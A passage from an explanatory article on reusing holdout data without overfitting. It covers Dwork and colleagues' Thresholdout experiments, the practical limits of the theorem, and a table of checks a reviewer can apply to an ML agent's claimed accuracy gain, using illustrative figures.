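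Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training rows and 10,000 held-out rows, each with a random label and 10,000 random columns. An analyst kept columns that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout gave a figure close to 50%. In a second experiment, 20 columns were related to the label, and the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

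Until the budget runs out, the theorem allows a number of questions exponential in *n*, the number of held-out rows, with every answer close to the truth. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the method can handle only about *n*² overfitted models.

The theorem's constants are also impractical. For 300 questions, ten of them about overfitted models, the theorem requires about 62 million held-out rows to keep every answer within 5 points of the truth at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and say the proof's values aren't meant for direct use.

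A further difficulty with ML agents is that a random forest often scores 100% on its training rows, so every question about one would use up some of the budget. However, Dwork and colleagues note that the proof also works with other estimates in place of the training score. An agent could submit its out-of-fold score, and the organiser would then spend the budget only when that score was wrong.

### A table for reviewers

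A reviewer can apply this table to a real claim by replacing the figures in the second column. The computing times assume 0.01 seconds per prediction and 24 hours per agent run. Untouched rows are often the scarcest resource, because they are no longer a fresh test once someone has used results on them to change the solution.

| What to report | Invented claim | Extra labelled data | Extra computation |
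|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates scored, and rows used | 300 candidates, 5,000 rows | None | None |
| Accuracy with shuffled labels | To be measured | None | One run of the final script |
| Paired result on untouched rows | 70 wins, 50 losses; gain 0.5 ± 0.27 points | 4,000 rows, or about 9,400 for a more reliable answer | About 2.7 processor-hours for 4,000 rows |
| Best single model, one-seed recipe, full blend and equal-cost baseline | 85.0%, 85.4%, 85.5% and 85.4% | None beyond a test set large enough to separate them | About 31 more trained networks, plus predictions |
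| Gain over new runs of the whole agent | 0.26 ± 0.14 points over five runs | None | Five days on the agent's hardware |
| Paired result in the intended setting | 58 wins, 62 losses; gain −0.1 ± 0.27 points | 4,000 rows from the new setting | About 2.7 processor-hours |
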